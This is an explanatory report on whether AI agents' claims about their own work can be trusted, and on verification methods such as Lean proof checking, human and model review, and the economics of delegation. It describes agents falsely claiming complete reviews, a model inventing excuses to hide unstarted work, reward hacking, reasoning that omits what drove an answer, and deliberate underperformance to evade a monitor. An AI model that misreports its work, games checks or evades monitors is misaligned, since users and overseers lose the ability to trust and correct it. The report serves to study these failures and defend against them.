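These counts show that on such jobs, a claim of completeness is weak evidence of a complete review. In the best case for trusting the claim, all 366 agents that touched every file also claimed a complete review, and 47% of the 775 claims would be true. A user who hadn't read the report could already have put the chance of a complete review at 32%, so the claim adds at most 15 percentage points.

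Models misled users in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left files untouched, its report falsely described the review as complete 59% of the time and disclosed the gap the other 41%. Grok-4.6's reports made that false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but they didn't mention the gap in 66% and disclosed it in 24%. Grok's reports therefore disclosed gaps less often than Opus 5's, though they would look more honest if only false claims were counted. GPT-5.6-luna misled users most often, in 96% of its incomplete runs.

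Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. They missed more because they left relevant lines unread, and the false claim hid this from the user. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and only 1.8% when they hadn't.

The agents that admitted gaps missed even more defects. Many of these admissions came from the proof review, where defects were generally harder to spot. Because the jobs differed in difficulty, the 1.8 isn't an exact measure of the effect of a false claim.

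Getting agents to read more didn't make their reports more honest. In another 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues told agents either to delegate substantial parts of the review to helper agents or to do it all themselves. With helpers, more runs touched every file. But when a review with helpers was still incomplete, the agent misled the user in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Among the Claude models, helpers made misleading reports more common. More capable models in the same family were no more candid about the gaps in their reviews.

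The researchers developed these jobs mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, and chose large sets of interconnected files because simpler ones didn't reliably bring out the behaviour. The percentages therefore describe long, demanding reviews and would probably be lower for an agent reading three short files.

### Reports in everyday use

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined reports that agents had written for real developers. They took at most one report from each randomly chosen session and compared it with the agent's record. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

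"Unfaithful" is a broader term here than "overclaiming" is in OverclaimBench. It includes claims that go beyond what the record establishes, even if they later prove true. For example, if an agent says a fix works after running a check that couldn't have shown this, the claim is unfaithful even if the fix does work.

To see what goes wrong, the researchers also analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then taken back. More than two-thirds (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. Three examples show the range:

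- An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong repository.
- An agent added code to create missing database tables and assured the user that they would now exist. Its code threw away every instruction, because each one began with a comment.
- An agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14.

Each of these agents had done real work, but its report was wrong about the result. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out such a problem. The agents' recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, though it was under 5.6 minutes in half the cases.

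*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* classifies 22.58% of its 16,118 episodes of misalignment as misreporting, or about one episode for every six of its 20,574 sessions. An episode counts only if the developer visibly objected, so the study can't measure the false reports that developers believed, which may do the most harm. We can't estimate those by comparing the 22.58% with the 37.24% either, because the first is based on developers' objections and the second on reports that don't match the record.

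Misreporting also made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share. Episodes of all kinds became less frequent. This is consistent with training having improved the work faster than the reports, but the models, users and tasks changed over the same period.

Severe overselling seems to be much rarer. A language model that judged 8,600 real coding sessions by a stricter standard found it in about 1.8% of them. To count as severe, a false claim had to be flagrant, such as an invented test result, or have serious consequences, such as hiding the loss of a user's data. The true rate may be higher, because omissions are hard to spot without checking the whole record.

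These rates are compatible because the 80.4% is a share of unfinished reviews on demanding jobs, the 37.24% is a share of ordinary reports, and the 1.8% is a share of sessions with a serious case.

### Wrong objective or carelessness

A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. The Codex test partly answers this for unread files. Under that test, a model is misaligned if it could identify what the user wanted and could have produced it but didn't.

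The agents in OverclaimBench could write honest reports, since every model disclosed a gap in at least three runs. The user also asked how they had scoped the review, which was good evidence that the user wanted an honest report. It is less certain that an agent could detect, while writing its report, that it had missed some files, because this required comparing a list of files with a long record of its own actions.

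Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This is good evidence that many of the false claims weren't slips of memory, because agents that had just lost count should make false claims most often when they had missed only a little.

We would also expect careless errors to go in both directions, with some agents reporting that they skipped files they had read. Smyth and colleagues didn't count such errors, but Greenblatt's experience suggests that they would be rare, because the models almost never volunteered doubts about the quality of their own work.

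Many everyday cases look more like carelessness. The agent that sent its changes to the wrong repository may well have believed it had delivered them, and a human programmer could make the same mistake. The agent that counted 14 to-do files gained little by it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* could not determine a cause from the log for 48% of misreporting episodes. Helper agents are another source of innocent errors. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on their claims without verifying them.

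Carelessness and a wrong objective can also have the same origin. If training never penalized an agent for unverified claims, it did little to teach the agent to verify them. The user would then see honest mistakes that all make the work look better than it is.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have produced the false claims. The first is that graders saw only the report and preferred reports that sounded complete, so an agent that admitted a gap scored worse. OpenAI has given a similar explanation for o3's false claims about its own actions. The second is that the training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Nothing in training then separated doing the work from reporting that it was done, just as nothing in CoinRun's training levels separated reaching the coin from running to the right.

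Better graders would help if the first explanation is right, and longer or more tedious training tasks would help if the second is. OverclaimBench doesn't test either explanation. The best evidence that beliefs about a grader can cause dishonesty is still the late o3 checkpoint, which broke its promise far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. Nobody has published that comparison for the models in OverclaimBench.

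### Asking the model directly

The reviewing agent might leave a gap out of its report but admit it when the user asks, as Greenblatt typically found. A model that had just claimed success would immediately say no when asked "did you complete the full instructions?" In another case, a model built a set of test questions, some of which revealed part of their answers. It presented a sample without comment, but pointed out the problem as soon as Greenblatt asked whether it noticed any issues.

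These answers help a user who thinks to ask. They are also evidence against an innocent explanation of the original report, because the model could identify the fault without being told what it was. That evidence isn't conclusive, since a question may prompt a check that the model had never made.

Asking a model directly whether its work contains mistakes doesn't always reveal them. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist whose account appears in the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, used Claude to help write a paper. After several rounds of corrections, Schwartz asked Claude to double-check for mistakes, and it found none. Schwartz then discovered that Claude had dropped one source of uncertainty from a plot because the effect looked too large, and had adjusted a curve to make it smoother.

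A commenter in the same discussion quoted a worse case from an Anthropic system card, a document that a developer publishes about a model's testing. A version of Claude Mythos Preview had never started part of a job. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking on the work would delay it further. The examples in that part of the card came from various versions of the model, so this may not have been the version that Anthropic released.

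Yang and colleagues selected cases in which agents had admitted gaps when challenged, so those cases can't be used to estimate how often agents do this. OverclaimBench doesn't measure it either, because nobody questioned the agents after they reported. For now, the claim that models usually admit gaps when questioned rests on the experience of people who use them a lot.

The wording of the user's question also affects how reliable the report is. Greenblatt noticed that asking a model to look for issues sometimes led it to assume there were some. If a user asks the reviewing agent "What did you miss?", it may therefore invent a gap. "Which of the forty files did you not open?" is a better question because it has a definite answer that someone can check against the record.

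### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user or developer may be able to read it. If an agent wrote there that it would skip the last fifteen files and claim otherwise, a reader would know it intended to deceive. The late o3 checkpoint was almost this explicit in its reasoning when it planned to deceive its supervisor. But reasoning without such a plan is much weaker evidence of honesty, because models often leave out things that affected what they did.

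*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' reasoning mentions the hints that influence their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted option when the hint was there, the hint had presumably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

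Reinforcement learning on correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Both models are old, and a hint in a quiz is very different from an unread file. The design is still useful because it gives researchers independent evidence of what influenced the answer.

Evidence from 2026 also supports this. Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 versions they studied took actions aimed at the grader more often than they wrote about satisfying it. Heidari and colleagues found that the models they studied rarely wrote that they had recognised a test, even when the models' internal activity distinguished tests from real use.

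In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, a researcher described an example closer to false reporting. A model played a game in which it had to link words that form common phrases, and a reward model scored the result. The model learned to insist that its phrases were very common even when they weren't. It usually didn't mention this trick in its reasoning.

Reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. In tests that challenged it to evade a monitor, it sometimes escaped detection by deliberately underperforming. Because these tests pushed the model to hide something, they don't show that it does so in ordinary work.

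Even completely faithful reasoning would not guarantee an accurate report. An agent that never thinks about the files it left unread may still claim a complete review out of habit. Its reasoning may then show no sign of a problem, and only the record of opened files would show that the claim is false.

### Training models to admit faults

If training taught models to claim success, it might also teach them to admit failure. The difficulty is that the grader must be able to recognise a false claim. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 to a report that looks complete, 0 to a false claim that it catches, and *a* to an honest report of unfinished work. If it catches a share *c* of false claims, then a false claim earns 1 − *c* on average, and training favours honesty only when:

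*a* > 1 − *c*

If an honest report of a gap earns 0.3, the grader has to catch more than 70% of false claims for honesty to earn more on average than lying. With a higher *a*, a weaker grader is enough, but if admitting a gap earned nearly as much as finishing the job, the agent would have little reason to read the last fifteen files.

After finding that o3 made false claims about its actions, OpenAI made *c* very high by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The grader doesn't need to inspect the work on such a task, because any claim of success must be false.

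The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues found that the three they tested misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs, and explicitly claimed a complete review in 48.4%. Whatever the models learned from this training did not carry over well to long reviews that they could have finished. The result doesn't show that the training had no effect, since nobody tested the same models without it.

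One possible reason is that an impossible task and a tedious one look very different to the agent. A model might learn to report failure when a tool is broken or an input is missing, but never learn to report that it stopped early. To teach that, developers would need tasks that agents can finish but often don't, and a grader that can see which files the agent opened. Smyth and colleagues likewise argue that a grader needs evidence from the whole run, because a convincing final message doesn't prove that the work was done.

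In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a report, called a confession, on whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and had no effect on the reward for the answer, so the model had nothing to gain by defending its answer. When the model lied or left out shortcomings in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

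This fits what Greenblatt found when asking models directly. A model may have learned to make its main report look good and still answer accurately when asked about it separately. But the confession is also a model output that a grader scored, so its honesty depends on how well that grader could judge it. A model also can't confess to a fault it hasn't noticed.

A developer or user can also instruct a model to be candid, without further training. For example, the reviewing agent might not mention the file it couldn't open until its instructions tell it to list every file it couldn't read.

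The user would then get a better report, and would also know that the agent could have mentioned the file all along. That would satisfy the first part of the Codex test, but it wouldn't show why the agent had left it out. The agent might have learned that reports of trouble score badly, or it might not have treated the file as worth mentioning until instructed to.

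## Which results can be checked without knowing the objective?

Suppose a user asks a model for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, and the model answers 89 and 97. The user can confirm the answer by multiplying them, without knowing whether the model's objective was to help, to score well with a grader or to reproduce a page from its training data.

The same is true whenever a check accepts only correct work. Let s be the share of a model's outputs that are correct, and f the share of its incorrect outputs that the check accepts. If the check accepts every correct output, then:

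P(correct | accepted) = s / (s + (1 − s) × f)

When f is 0, this equals 1 whatever the value of s. The objective can affect how often the model succeeds, but not whether accepted work is correct. For any other f, the user also needs to know s, which depends partly on what the model was trying to do. The table shows the share of accepted work that is correct.

| Incorrect work accepted | If 90% of outputs are correct | If 50% are correct | If 10% are correct |
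|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 99% | 92% |
| 20% | 98% | 83% | 36% |
| 50% | 95% | 67% | 18% |

A small f protects less against a model that can keep trying. If each wrong attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing, a model that submits 100 wrong attempts will get at least one accepted about 63% of the time.

Machine-checked proof is the method least likely to let wrong work pass. Software tests are less reliable because agents can pass them without doing the work. Review by people or other models is usually weaker still, since wrong work can be persuasive.

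### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A theorem's statement and its proof are both written as code, and the proof records every step. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from fixed rules of logic, a few standard axioms or results it has already accepted.

People rarely write out all these steps themselves. They use search programs called tactics and, increasingly, language models. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that tactics can have bugs without making Lean unsound, because the kernel checks the finished proof. For the same reason, a proof from a model trained only to pass the kernel's check is, once it passes, as valid as one from a careful mathematician.

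A recent example concerns two formulas for tables of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, too, the formulas differ only in their signs. There are fast ways to compute the determinant, but with the best known method for the permanent, the work keeps doubling as the table grows, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026). In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no fast method that uses only addition and multiplication. Mathematicians write this as VP ≠ VNP, where VP is roughly the class of formulas that have such a method and VNP is a wider class that includes the permanent.

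In November 2026, an internal Claude model proved VP ≠ VNP. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 70-page paper and roughly 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later. That proof took a different route and came with some 440,000 lines of Lean, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Nobody needed to know either model's objective to trust the steps of its proof.

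According to the guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, readers of such a proof should still check that the code compiles, that the build includes the file with the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Without the last check, an author could declare the theorem as a new axiom and then "prove" it by citing that axiom.

Very long proofs can be difficult to compile. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been leading a human effort to formalise the same theorem, tried to compile them and quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

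### Errors in the checker

The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the conjecture that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and otherwise tripling it and adding one, always leads to 1. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Lean's kernel did not check one part of a definition. The disproof also passed an older version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug there. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report.

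The case divided experts on the value of a second checker. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no instance where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. De Moura still recommends independent checkers, because this proof needed two different bugs to succeed and one was already fixed in the current version of nanoda. A second checker makes accidental errors less likely to get through, but it offers less protection against a model that searches for bugs in both checkers. Kumar couldn't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

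Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura says the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker itself if the set theory the proof relies on is consistent. Bugs could remain in the software that compiles and runs the checker, so the developers also made a version in another programming language. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians checked it with con-leche.

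Models may exploit such bugs without anyone intending it. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on a bug in an older version of Lean, where a command reported success even though the theorem hadn't gone through the kernel's ordinary check. The model may not have been looking for bugs, because training that rewards accepted proofs will reinforce a trick that works even if the model first found it by accident.

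### Theorems that miss the meaning

Even a perfect kernel can't check whether a Lean statement means what its author intended. The Claude paper on VP ≠ VNP covers every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. In some fields, 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus signs have the same effect. The permanent equals the determinant in these fields and is easy to compute, so a proof for them has to use a different formula. A reader has to check that the Lean theorem covers these fields.

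Buzzard gives a simpler example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake would come to light as soon as someone tried to prove the statement, because no proof exists. A mistake that makes the statement easier is more dangerous, since the proof will succeed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems used to test models, along with their variants, and found several mistakes of this kind:

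- One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. The Lean version left out the second part.
- Another contained an assumption that nothing could satisfy. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the proof was trivial.
- In some problems, subtraction didn't work as the author expected. With natural numbers, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0.

Automated checkers raised 4,833 warnings across roughly 10,000 problems, and for 398 they could prove that something was wrong. These figures don't give an error rate, because many of the problems are duplicates and some warnings are false alarms. The checkers also can't determine whether a sound statement matches what its author intended.

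Sometimes the Lean code proves a real result, but not the main one in the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with such code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who had only heard that the paper "came with Lean code" might easily assume that it did.

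Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof, but it can still be a lot. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines of code. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the most unusual groups. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made such an exact list false.

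The informal problem can also be flawed. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems written in Lean, distinguishes translation errors from informal problems that lack detail or were never worded as intended. Repeated attempts to formalise Paul Erdős's problem 978 led mathematicians to refine its original wording. The collection's maintainers also run AI systems on it periodically, because an unexpected solution may reveal a badly stated problem.

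### When a correct proof isn't what the user wanted

A user who wants to know whether their own argument works may not find out from a Lean proof of the same theorem. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 rather than 1 when x is 0. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof instead.

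The model's output passed the kernel but didn't do what the user asked. A user who checked only that the code compiled would think their own argument was correct.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same problem in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one step, the paper states a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They argue that readers can't rely on Lean for the paper's intermediate results, which other mathematicians may want to use. They accept that the Lean code establishes the final theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

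The theorem may also not be the one people wanted proved. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether fluid flow under the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", or become infinitely fast at some point. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof relies on a contrived outside force acting on the fluid. The official wording from 2000 allows such a force, but most experts were interested in fluids without one. Three other mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't work without the force.

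Not everyone regards the force as a loophole. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach behind the proof, told Howlett that including a force makes sense because every known fluid is subject to one. Still, checking the proof against the official wording couldn't have shown which version mathematicians cared about more. The request and the intent had differed for 26 years, but the difference mattered little until someone found a solution that satisfied only the request.

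In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a broader version of this complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that AI companies now produce solutions too quickly for anyone to do this work or to properly credit earlier research.

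Their argument applies even if every proof is correct. People could rarely solve a famous problem without understanding something new, so a solution was a good proxy for understanding. AI systems can now produce the solution without giving anyone that understanding, and Lean checks only the solution.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in one of the *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups was already too long for any one person to absorb fully. On this view, a community can study an AI's proof afterward, as it would a difficult human one. That may well happen for the most important results, but people have to do the work,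 and the fact that a proof passes the kernel is no evidence that they have.

### Review by people

Most work has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so someone has to judge it. Unlike Lean, human reviewers can consider whether a result is what the user wanted. Buzzard thinks any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the mistake in the Fermat example. However, reviewers accept some incorrect work.

In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, training raised the share of wrong programs that reviewers accepted from 29.6% to 47.9%. If half of each model's programs were correct and reviewers accepted all of those, about 77% of the accepted programs would be correct before training and 68% after. A reviewer's record with one model may therefore not apply to the next.

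Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two people each independently accept 47.9% of wrong programs, both will accept about 23% of them. But if the same confident explanation misleads them both, the second review adds little. Reviewers are less likely to be misled this way if they examine the files and the agent's log before reading its report.

Experts can also divide the work with a machine. A mathematician can let the kernel check the 73,000 lines of Lean and read only the definitions and the final statement, where human judgement is useful.

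### Review by other models

Another model can read far more than a person can and is sometimes good at finding specific faults. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare one lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean version. They made the task easier by telling it which lemma worried them. In less than four minutes, it found that one version had four derivatives and the other had five, and it gave the relevant lines of code. The researchers could confirm the difference by reading those lines, so they didn't have to trust the model.

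A reviewer's statement that it found nothing wrong is much harder to confirm. In Greenblatt's experience at Redwood Research, reviews by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work but often failed on harder work. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that an agent had achieved something when it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating the agent had done, and it happened far more often without that instruction.

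An agent can also influence who reviews its work and how. When agents started their own reviewers, they sometimes wrote instructions that led to less critical reviews. When a reviewer objected that part of the job was missing, the agent might call the missing part future work, a known limitation or a result of time pressure that didn't exist, and reviewers often accepted these excuses.

A reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to how much an agent had achieved, because runs in which the agent cheated and exaggerated tended to accomplish less but look better. Someone who generated several attempts and kept the highest-rated one could therefore end up with one of the worst.

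Greenblatt didn't measure how often each problem occurred, but these observations suggest that reviewers should receive the original files and instructions from the user, not from the agent under review. Telling the reviewer to ignore existing write-ups helps, though Greenblatt still had problems when using that instruction.

Debate is another way to use models as reviewers. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. The hope is that a false claim will be easier to expose than to defend. If one model claims that 8,633 is a prime number, for example, its opponent only has to point out that 89 divides it, which any judge can confirm.

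Debate works less well when the dispute can't be narrowed to something the judge can check. Suppose one model claims that files 26 to 40 contain no security flaws. An opponent that finds a flaw can win by showing it, but if it finds none, the judge learns only that this opponent found none. The debaters may also have learned to win the judge's approval, in which case a judge who can't check their claims may choose the more persuasive debater.

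### What the checks leave out

A user can check some claims in the forty-file review without trusting the agent. If the agent reports a flaw in file twelve, it can supply an input that makes the program fail, and the user can run the program on that input. The user can also check the log to see which files the agent opened. Neither check shows that the agent looked carefully for flaws in a file where it reported none, and no single example can show that there are no other flaws.

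A formal proof can sometimes close part of this gap. Claude's proof about con-leche rules out a class of bugs in that program. To do the same for the forty files, someone would first have to define exactly what "secure" means for them. A proof could then show, for example, that the program never reads memory it shouldn't, but it wouldn't rule out kinds of attack that the definition left out.

Other parts of the review depend on judgement. The user wanted the serious flaws first, but how serious a flaw is may depend on who uses the software and what an attacker could gain. Two competent reviewers might rank the same flaws differently, and neither ranking would be provably wrong. An agent optimizing mainly for its grader's score could put the most impressive-sounding flaws first without making any entry in its report false.

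Greenblatt found that models seemed to do worst on this kind of work. They often seemed to barely try on writing and conceptual tasks that a program couldn't help grade. A user can ask the agent to explain its ranking and then check the facts it cites, but has to decide independently whether those facts justify ranking one flaw above another.

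## When should consequential work be handed to a model?

A user who can check only part of the reviewing agent's work still has to decide whether to give the agent the job. People face the same decision when they hire a builder, a lawyer or a surgeon whose work they can't judge. Economists have studied what goes wrong in these arrangements, and much of what they found applies to the forty-file review.

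One problem is *hidden action*, where an employer sees the result but not how hard the worker tried. A bad result may just be bad luck. Employers often respond by paying for results, but this works only if they can measure the results they want. For example, a reviewer paid for each flaw found may report many trivial ones.

Contracts are also *incomplete*, because nobody can foresee every situation. For example, an instruction to review forty files doesn't cover a file that won't open. If a human contractor silently skipped that file, professional customs, and ultimately a court, could supply the missing term. Legal scholars have long stressed that contracts between people depend on this outside support. A model has learned much about professional customs from its training text and may follow them, but no court can hold it to them.

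The hardest services to buy are what economists call *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards. A driver who pays for new brakes may never learn whether the old ones were worn out. A security review is similar, because a missed flaw can stay hidden for years.

### Where the comparison with people fails

Reputation and liability limit many of these problems when people do the work. A contractor who skips fifteen files may lose clients or have to pay damages. A model has no career or money to lose. Its developer can lose money, and bad publicity can push the company to fix a fault, but one poor review among millions of jobs will hardly affect the developer's reputation. A good record is also weaker evidence about the next job if the developer has since replaced the model.

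Copies of a model share its faults, so a hundred copies of one agent might all overlook the same kind of flaw. Among a hundred human reviewers, some will be careless, but they will rarely all miss the same kind of flaw.

In other ways, a model is easier to supervise than a person. A user can give it hundreds of trial jobs, plant known flaws in them, run the same job twice and log every action, which few contractors would accept. The log makes the model's actions more visible than a person's, provided someone has time to read it.

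### A rule for deciding

On average, delegating a job is worthwhile if:

b − c − p(1 − d)L > 0

Here b is the benefit of having the model do the job, and c is the cost of checking its work. p is the probability that the work contains a serious flaw, d is the share of such flaws that the check catches, and L is the loss from a flaw the check misses.

Suppose delegating a job to a model brings a benefit of $200, checking the output costs $40, 5% of jobs are flawed, the check catches 60% of flaws, and a missed flaw costs $5,000. The expected loss from missed flaws is 0.05 × 0.4 × 5,000 = $100, which leaves an average gain of $60. If the check catches only 20% of flaws, the expected loss doubles to $200, and delegation loses $40 on average. Delegation breaks even when the check catches 36% of flaws.

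Delegation would lose $50 on average without a check and gain $60 with the better one. The worse check costs $40 and prevents $50 of expected losses, a net saving of only $10.

How a model is trained affects both p and d. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, training reduced the share of wrong programs that reviewers caught from about 70% to 52%. With the other numbers unchanged, that drop would cut the gain from $86 to $40.

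The rule simplifies by assuming that all serious flaws are equally harmful and that a flaw takes no effort to repair once someone finds it. It also compares delegation only with leaving the job undone. A user who would otherwise hire a person should do the same calculation for that person, who also makes mistakes, and compare the results.

The rule also requires knowing p and d. A user may have a fair idea of p for short files in a common language but not for four hundred files in an unusual one. With a 60% detection rate, delegation is no longer worthwhile once more than 8% of jobs are flawed.

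Where a check is placed also matters. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models chains of agents in which each agent works on the previous one's output. Checking an agent's input can catch faults it would have inherited, but not ones it introduces itself. Even perfect input checks therefore don't bring the error rate to zero, and the final output needs its own check.

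### When every copy has the same fault

The rule gives an average for one job. Suppose the user delegates 100 jobs with the original numbers. If flaws arise independently, about five jobs will be flawed, and the check will miss two of those flaws. The missed flaws cost $10,000, and the benefits after paying for checks are $16,000, so the average total gain is $6,000.

Now suppose the flaws have a common cause. There is a 5% chance that the model has a fault that spoils every job of this kind, and if it does, a 40% chance that the check can't detect that fault. The average gain is still $6,000, but there is now a 2% chance that every job is spoiled and the check doesn't detect it.

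| | Independent flaws | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from 100 jobs | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Chance of losing money overall | 14% | 2% |
| Loss in roughly the worst 2% of cases | $14,000 or more | $484,000 |

When errors share a cause, they add up across tasks instead of evening out. A small company might survive a loss of $14,000 but not one of $484,000, so it shouldn't treat shared and independent errors alike just because the average loss is the same. If many companies use the same model, they may all suffer the loss at about the same time.

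A shared fault is less dangerous if the check has an independent 60% chance of catching it on each job. The user would then have a 94% chance of noticing it within the first three jobs and could stop.

### Twenty edits to a document

Using the rule requires an estimate of p. Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft measured one source of flaws, the damage models do to documents while editing them, in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026). Their test, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

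Grading edits in 52 fields would normally take a lot of expert time, so the researchers chose edits that a model can undo. In one task, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then has to merge them back into one file, in date order, in a new session. A perfect model would return the original accounts. The researchers chained ten such round trips, for a total of 20 edits, and compared the final document with the original.

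A separate program for each field scores documents by comparing their content rather than their wording. A recipe's score falls sharply if 200 grams of butter becomes 800 grams, but 0.2 kilograms counts as the same amount. The table shows results for five of the 19 models. A severe error is a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one severe error |
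|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 71.5% |

The best three models corrupted an average of about 25% of the content, and all 19 models averaged about 50%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short trial can be a poor guide to how a model will do on a long job.

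Models usually got many round trips almost perfectly right and then lost a large part of the document in a single one. These severe errors accounted for about 80% of all the damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, which a user is probably less likely to notice.

Results also varied widely between fields. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% or more in only 11 of the 52 fields. A programmer who has learned to trust a model with code could therefore badly misjudge how it will handle accounting records.

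Longer documents degraded more. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. In the set-up tested, four OpenAI models scored about six points lower when they had tools to edit files and run code.

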